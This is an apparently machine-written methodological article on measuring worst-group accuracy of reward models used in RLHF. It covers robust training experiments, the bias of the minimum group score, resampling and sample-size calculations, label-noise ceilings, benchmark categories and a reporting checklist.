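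Jian and Yang tested the method on a synthetic task built from short social media posts. Each prompt was the first four tokens of a post, and the preferred completion was the one that scored highest on a mixture of fear and anger. K-means clustering of the prompt and response embeddings gave six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. In the test of group robustness, all six groups were equally common. The table shows accuracy on that test, averaged over three runs.

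| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.7% | 77.1% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| WDPO | 82.7% | 78.9% | 87.2% | 80.9% |
| TPO, group part only | 83.0% | 76.8% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| TPO, all three parts | 84.6% | 81.7% | 89.1% | 83.5% |

On Qwen, the full method improved worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Most of the gain seems to come from the prompt part, which reached 80.4% by itself. On Llama, the full method barely changed worst-group accuracy, while WDPO and Dr. DPO lowered it by 2.6 and 3.6 points. When the researchers also replaced words in the prompts and changed the mixture of fear and anger, TPO raised worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 79.9% on Qwen and from 82.6% to 83.2% on Llama.

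The gains on larger models are harder to interpret. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, worst-group accuracy after the change in group proportions rose from 80.7% to 86.9%. But ordinary DPO did worse on this model than on the smaller Llama, and the same was true of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO helps more when there is more room for improvement. Alternatively, the DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned for the larger models.

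The group part alone barely changed worst-group accuracy, although the test was designed for it. Its effect was 0.6 points on Qwen and less than 0.1 on Llama, smaller than the variation of one or two points between runs. At least three reasons could explain this.

The radius was probably too small. Going from the training proportions to equal ones requires moving 32% of the weight between groups, but the largest radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the test mixture was outside every uncertainty set they used. At a radius of 0.2, the smallest group's weight could rise from 3% to at most 23%, and only if no other group gained weight.

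The way they chose the settings may also have hidden a benefit. They compared settings by average accuracy on validation data with the same skewed proportions as the training data, where the smallest group made up 3% of the pairs. Choosing settings by average accuracy had badly hurt group DRO in experiments by Idrissi's team.

Finally, K-means clusters usually reflect topics, which may have little to do with the model's errors. A better test of the group component would use groups with a known bias, a radius large enough to reach the test proportions, and settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

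## Measuring worst-group accuracy

Many reported gains in worst-group accuracy are only a few points. Taking the lowest of several measured accuracies can by itself introduce an error of that size, so a developer can't tell from the lowest figure alone whether the worst group improved.

### Why the lowest observed accuracy is too low

Suppose a test set has ten groups of 200 pairs, and a reward model truly orders 70% of the pairs in every group correctly. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}$, or 3.2 points, so some groups come out above 70% and others below. The lowest of the ten is usually the group with the worst luck. For $K$ equally accurate groups with true accuracy $p$ and standard error $s$, its expected value is about

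$$p - c_K\,s$$

where $c_K$ is how far the lowest of $K$ standard normal draws falls below zero on average. For ten groups $c_K$ is 1.54, so the expected minimum is 65%. The model has no weak group, but the test seems to reveal one that is 5 points behind.

Splitting the same pairs into more groups makes the bias worse. In this table, 2,000 test pairs are split evenly, and the true accuracy is 70% in every group.

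| Groups | Pairs in each | Standard error | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 69.2% |
| 5 | 400 | 2.3 points | 67.3% |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 points | 65.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 4.6 points | 61.4% |

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, makes the same argument and adds that with more groups, it is also more likely that one is truly hard.

The bias depends on how the group accuracies are spread, so it may not cancel when two models are compared. Suppose a second model is right on 80% of pairs in nine groups and 68% in the tenth. The tenth group is so far behind that it nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy, so the expected minimum is about 68%. Replacing this model with the first one raises true worst-group accuracy from 68% to 70%, but the measured value falls on average from about 68% to 65%.

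Choosing the best of several models adds an error in the other direction. If five models all have the first model's true accuracies, and their measurement errors are independent, the highest of their five observed minimums will be about 2 points above the average. Testing all five on the same pairs reduces this effect because their errors are then correlated.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a group's improvement even when there is no noise. If training raises the worst group from 60% to 72% while the next-worst stays at 63%, worst-group accuracy rises by only 3 points, although the group that was originally worst gained 12.

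### Inflated and deflated gains in practice

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (November 2026), Marchenko and Somov measured these effects in prompt optimization, where a program searches for better instructions to give a language model. They did not test reward models. Depending on the task, the model had to detect toxic comments, contradictions between sentences, or toxic comments in six languages. Each group's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

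The chance baseline estimates how large a gain luck could produce. The test examples were resampled 4,000 times. Each time, every prompt's observed gain was subtracted from its resampled gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and the largest remaining gain was recorded. The baseline is the average of these largest gains. The table gives the gains over the original prompt in points.

| Task | Groups | Prompts compared | Best worst-group gain | Chance baseline | Best gain for the initially worst group |
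|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 8 identities | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Contradictions | 10 genres | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 6 languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

On the first task, the winning prompt gained less than the best of 36 prompts would be expected to gain by chance. On the second, the gain was larger than chance could easily explain. The third task shows deflation. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%, but German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the worst language. The worst-group gain for that prompt was therefore only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

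The number of groups also affected the conclusions. When the researchers ignored genre and scored the contradiction task as a whole, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and compared the lowest group scores, typically none of the optimized prompts were significantly better.

Four prompts significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. None of them helped on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two did significant harm on at least one of these models. The total variation results on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B suggest that robust losses may depend on the model just as much.

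When groups are defined by a bias, a model can gain accuracy on one group by losing it on another. Marchenko and Somov found that one prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people by 22 points but lowered it on toxic ones from 82% to 61%, mostly because the model labeled fewer comments toxic overall. Shifting a reward model toward shorter responses can likewise raise accuracy on length-conflicting pairs and lower it on length-aligned ones. To distinguish this kind of shift from better judgment, Marchenko and Somov compared the optimized prompts with simple edits that changed only how strict the model was. A developer could build a similar baseline for a reward model by subtracting a length penalty from the average-loss model's scores and choosing the penalty's strength on validation pairs. Robust training is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms this baseline.

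### A procedure for measuring the gain

1. **Choose the worst group on one split and score it on another.** *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), a paper on measuring fairness in labor markets, recommends doing this in rotation. Divide the test data into folds, find the worst group using all the folds but one, measure that group on the remaining fold, and average the results. In the example with ten equal groups, this gives 70% on average instead of 65%. It can err upward, because the chosen group is not always the one that is truly worst, so the two estimates together give a rough range.

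2. **Follow a fixed group as well as the current worst.** Name the group before looking at the test results, or choose it on validation pairs. If it is simply the group with the lowest test score under the old model, part of its low score is probably bad luck, which makes the later gain look too large.

3. **Resample whole annotators and prompts, not single pairs.** Choices by the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If 200 pairs come from ten people with 20 pairs each, and the correlation within a person is 0.1, the variance is $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times as large as for independent pairs. The standard error is then 5.5 points instead of 3.2. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility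 in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a good model and a deliberately degraded one. In data where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Score both models on every resample, so that the difficulty of the pairs partly cancels out. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, supports paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

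4. **Shrink the estimates for small groups toward the mean.** *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives an example with medical data in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 people. Suppose groups average 70% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a group of 20 pairs scores 50%, the weighting that *PEBS* uses for individual raters gives an estimate of 66%. With 200 pairs, the estimate would be 56%. As *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) explains, such estimates accept some bias in exchange for less variance. They can also make a small group that really is badly served look normal, so the raw figure should appear beside the shrunken one.

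5. **Report the mean of the worst quarter of groups.** With ten groups, this is the average of the lowest two. It is less noisy than the minimum but still biased, with an expected value of 65.9% when every group is truly at 70%. With fewer than eight groups, a quarter rounds down to a single group and the statistic is just the minimum.

The last two steps make results more stable, partly because they make them depend less on the worst group. Marchenko and Somov split the toxic-comment test set in half many times and checked whether clear differences between prompts on one half had the same sign on the other. The signs matched for 60% of differences in the minimum, 69% of those in the mean of the worst quarter, and 89% of those in the average over groups. But their smoothed versions of the minimum mostly ranked the prompts as the plain average did, and they concluded that smoothing is not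 a remedy. These statistics should accompany the minimum and the fixed group, not replace them.

No procedure can rescue a group with too few people, such as the smallest groups in the PRISM audit.

### How many pairs a 5-point gain requires

Two models that answer the same pairs differ only on those that exactly one of them gets right. If these make up a share $u$ of the group and the true gain is $\delta$, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

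$$n = 7.85\,\frac{u-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a gain of 5 points, this comes to 306 pairs if $u$ is 10%, 620 if it is 20%, and 934 if it is 30%. If the models were tested on separate sets of pairs, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 pairs for each model. The 200 pairs per group in the earlier example are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more when $u$ is 20%.

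These figures are for one group named in advance. A developer who tests all ten groups and corrects for the number of tests needs about 1,050 pairs per group instead of 620. If the differences between the models are also correlated within annotators, as in step 3, the requirement can nearly triple. Few preference datasets have that many held-out pairs from a small population. Length-conflicting pairs are easier to obtain because any large preference dataset contains thousands of them.

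Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ in each group's accuracy, and adding test pairs does not reduce that difference. Supporting a claim about a training method, rather than about one trained model, therefore requires running each method with several seeds.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Label noise limits measured accuracy as well as training loss. If 80% of a group's labels mark the better response and the rest are random errors, a perfect reward model scores 80% on that group. The group with the lowest accuracy is therefore not always the one with the most room to improve. If a model scores 70% on this group and 75% on a group with 95% correct labels, it is 10 points below the maximum on the first and 20 points below on the second.

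Repeated labels give an estimate of the ceiling. If each label is independently right with probability $p$, two annotators agree on a share $a=p^2+(1-p)^2$ of pairs, which gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Annotator agreement of 68% implies an accuracy ceiling of 80%. The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard and treats disagreement as error, although two annotators may want different things. In that case, a model given the annotator's identity or group could exceed the ceiling.

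With more labels per pair, agreement can be measured as the average share of annotators who side with the majority, but this inflates agreement because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, reports 74.1% on this measure with five raters. Five raters flipping coins would average 68.8%, so the reported figure is only about 5 points above chance.

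Splitting the annotators avoids the problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from the first and scores the classifier on the second. For preference pairs, a developer could take the majority choice of one half and measure how often labels from the other half match it. If annotators chose at random, the estimate would be 50%. With few annotators the estimate is too low, because their majority can be wrong. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three annotators matches a new label only 74% of the time, while a model that was always right would match it 80% of the time. The paper treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the model and the ceiling were measured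 differently. Such a score probably doesn't mean that a reward model predicts people's choices better than other people do.

Noise does not necessarily explain a low score, either. PRISM's users rated each response, so a large difference between two ratings marks a clear preference. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models were much more accurate on training pairs with larger rating differences, but that the size of the difference had little effect on accuracy for unseen pairs, except at the extremes. If close calls were the main cause of errors on unseen pairs, clear preferences should have been much easier to predict.

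### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers normally tune the number of epochs, the weight decay and the weight step size on validation pairs. Experiments by Idrissi's team showed that worst-group validation accuracy is a better guide for this than average accuracy, but it requires group labels for the validation pairs.

It also makes the selected setting's validation score unreliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 70% in all ten groups, and tests them on 200 validation pairs per group. The lowest observed group accuracy averages 65% across settings, but the highest of these 20 minimums is about 68% if the settings' errors are independent. Taking the minimum over groups lowers the score, and taking the maximum over settings raises it. These two errors partly cancel here, but they may not in other cases.

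The final score must come from a third split not used in training or tuning. If held-out pairs also set the group weights during training, they need a separate fourth split. Each annotator and each prompt should appear in only one split. The validation split is also a good basis for choosing the fixed group to track on the test split.

Scoring a candidate on the same data used to select it can overstate its advantage. Marchenko and Somov checked whether the optimizer had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned in 12 searches on the six-language task. The candidate that scored best on the test data beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points on average. When they selected the best candidate on half of the test data and scored it on the other half, the advantage disappeared (−0.1 points).

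The rule for selecting among candidates also affects worst-group accuracy. On the contradiction task, selecting prompts from the same pool without a penalty for long prompts led to a significant worst-group gain 75% of the time on average, and adding the penalty reduced this to zero. If a developer uses a different selection rule for each training method, differences in worst-group accuracy may come from the rules rather than the methods.

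### Calibration as an alternative to robust training

A classifier can also fail one group in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (November 2026) studied prediction sets. Instead of one label, the classifier returns every label whose score passes a threshold. A calibration step sets the threshold so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label.

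With one shared threshold, an ordinary classifier's prediction sets covered the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds pictures but only 51% of those in the worst group. Giving each group its own threshold raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without retraining, but also increased the average size of that group's sets from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. Across eight combinations of dataset and image network, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

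The study also illustrates the biased minimum. With separate thresholds, the average coverage over the four groups was 90%, as intended, but the lowest was between 86% and 88%. This gap need not mean the method failed. When the researchers simulated a procedure that was exactly right for every group, its expected minimum was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on the celebrity photos, within half a point of the observed values.

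This study tested only binary image classifiers, not reward models. The method could be adapted to preference pairs, where the prediction set would contain one or both orders of the two responses. It would also work for groups based on length, because a pair is aligned if the longer response is labeled better and conflicting if the shorter one is. Each possible label therefore has its own threshold, which can be applied without knowing which response the person chose. This could help a developer decide which pairs to send to human reviewers. But separate thresholds don't change the scores, so best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning would exploit the same errors as before, and a reward model used as a training target would still need robust training.

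### Benchmark categories as groups

Public benchmarks report accuracy by category, so the lowest category score is the easiest worst-group figure to obtain. *RewardBench 2* has six categories, with 475 prompts on factuality, 160 on precise instructions, 183 on mathematics, 450 on safety, 495 on staying on topic, and 102 with several equally good answers. Its overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores. In most categories, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

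All 21 leading models in the 2025 paper scored lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter. Worst-group accuracy on this benchmark is therefore the score on that category's 160 prompts, and it mostly reflects which category is hardest. A score of 45% on those prompts has a standard error of 4 points.

Comparing each score with the best in the same category can change which category counts as a model's weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest score was 61.9, on precise instructions, but the best model scored only 66.3 there. On staying on topic, it scored 80.5 and the best model scored 98.4, so staying on topic is its weakest category by this measure. The comparison resembles excess loss, with other models' results used in place of the best attainable score.

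The categories describe prompts, so they also can't show whether a reward model serves one population of annotators worse than another or has a length bias in every category.

### Whether the worst group predicts the policy's behavior

The best evidence that a reward model's weak categories matter for the language model, or policy, it helps to train comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The paper used nine reward models to label data for DPO, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. It then compared how well different summaries of a reward model's accuracy in six categories predicted the votes. Summaries close to the minimum predicted them better than those close to the maximum, and the highest correlation was 0.80.

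With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to almost 1, so the advantage over a simple average is uncertain. The researchers also rescaled every category to the same mean and spread before taking the minimum. Much like the comparison with the best model in each category, their measure therefore shows where a reward model is weakest relative to the others, not where its raw accuracy is lowest.

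*RM-Bench* (2024) is closer to the problem of biased reward models. Its hard accuracy covers conflicting pairs, in which style favors the worse response. Across existing reward models, higher hard accuracy was correlated with policies that relied less on length and formatting. This is encouraging, but the models also differ in many other ways.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts downstream performance also depends on how the developer uses its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, and explains why this is not true for reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models, but a weaker relationship in reinforcement learning. Among the 17 reward models tested there,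 those scoring from 50 to 68 generally produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts, even if its score was among the highest. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy was also a weak predictor for reward models that write out their reasoning, because a model can choose the right response for a wrong reason.

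All these studies compare reward models that happened to differ. To show that robust training helps, an experiment would have to raise worst-group accuracy, train policies against the old and new reward models, and compare the responses each group of users receives. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show how to make that comparison. They divided votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, by the language of the prompt. The model that was strongest overall left a considerable gap for some languages.

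### A reporting checklist

A report of a worst-group gain should include:

1. The definition of each group, when the developer fixed it, and the number of pairs, prompts and annotators in it.
2. The accuracy of every group before and after, along with the average.
3. The gain in the minimum, the gain for a group named in advance, and the mean of the worst quarter if there are at least eight groups.
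4. Confidence intervals from resampling whole annotators and prompts, and the results of several training seeds.
5. How often the observed worst group remains the worst when the data are resampled.
6. The number of models and settings compared, and the gain that chance alone would give the best of them.
7. An estimated ceiling for each group, with the number of repeated labels behind it.
8. Which split served for training, tuning, choosing the worst group and final scoring.
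9. For groups based on a bias, the result of simply subtracting a penalty for that bias from the baseline's scores.
10. The quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of responses from at least two policies trained on the scores, by user group where possible.
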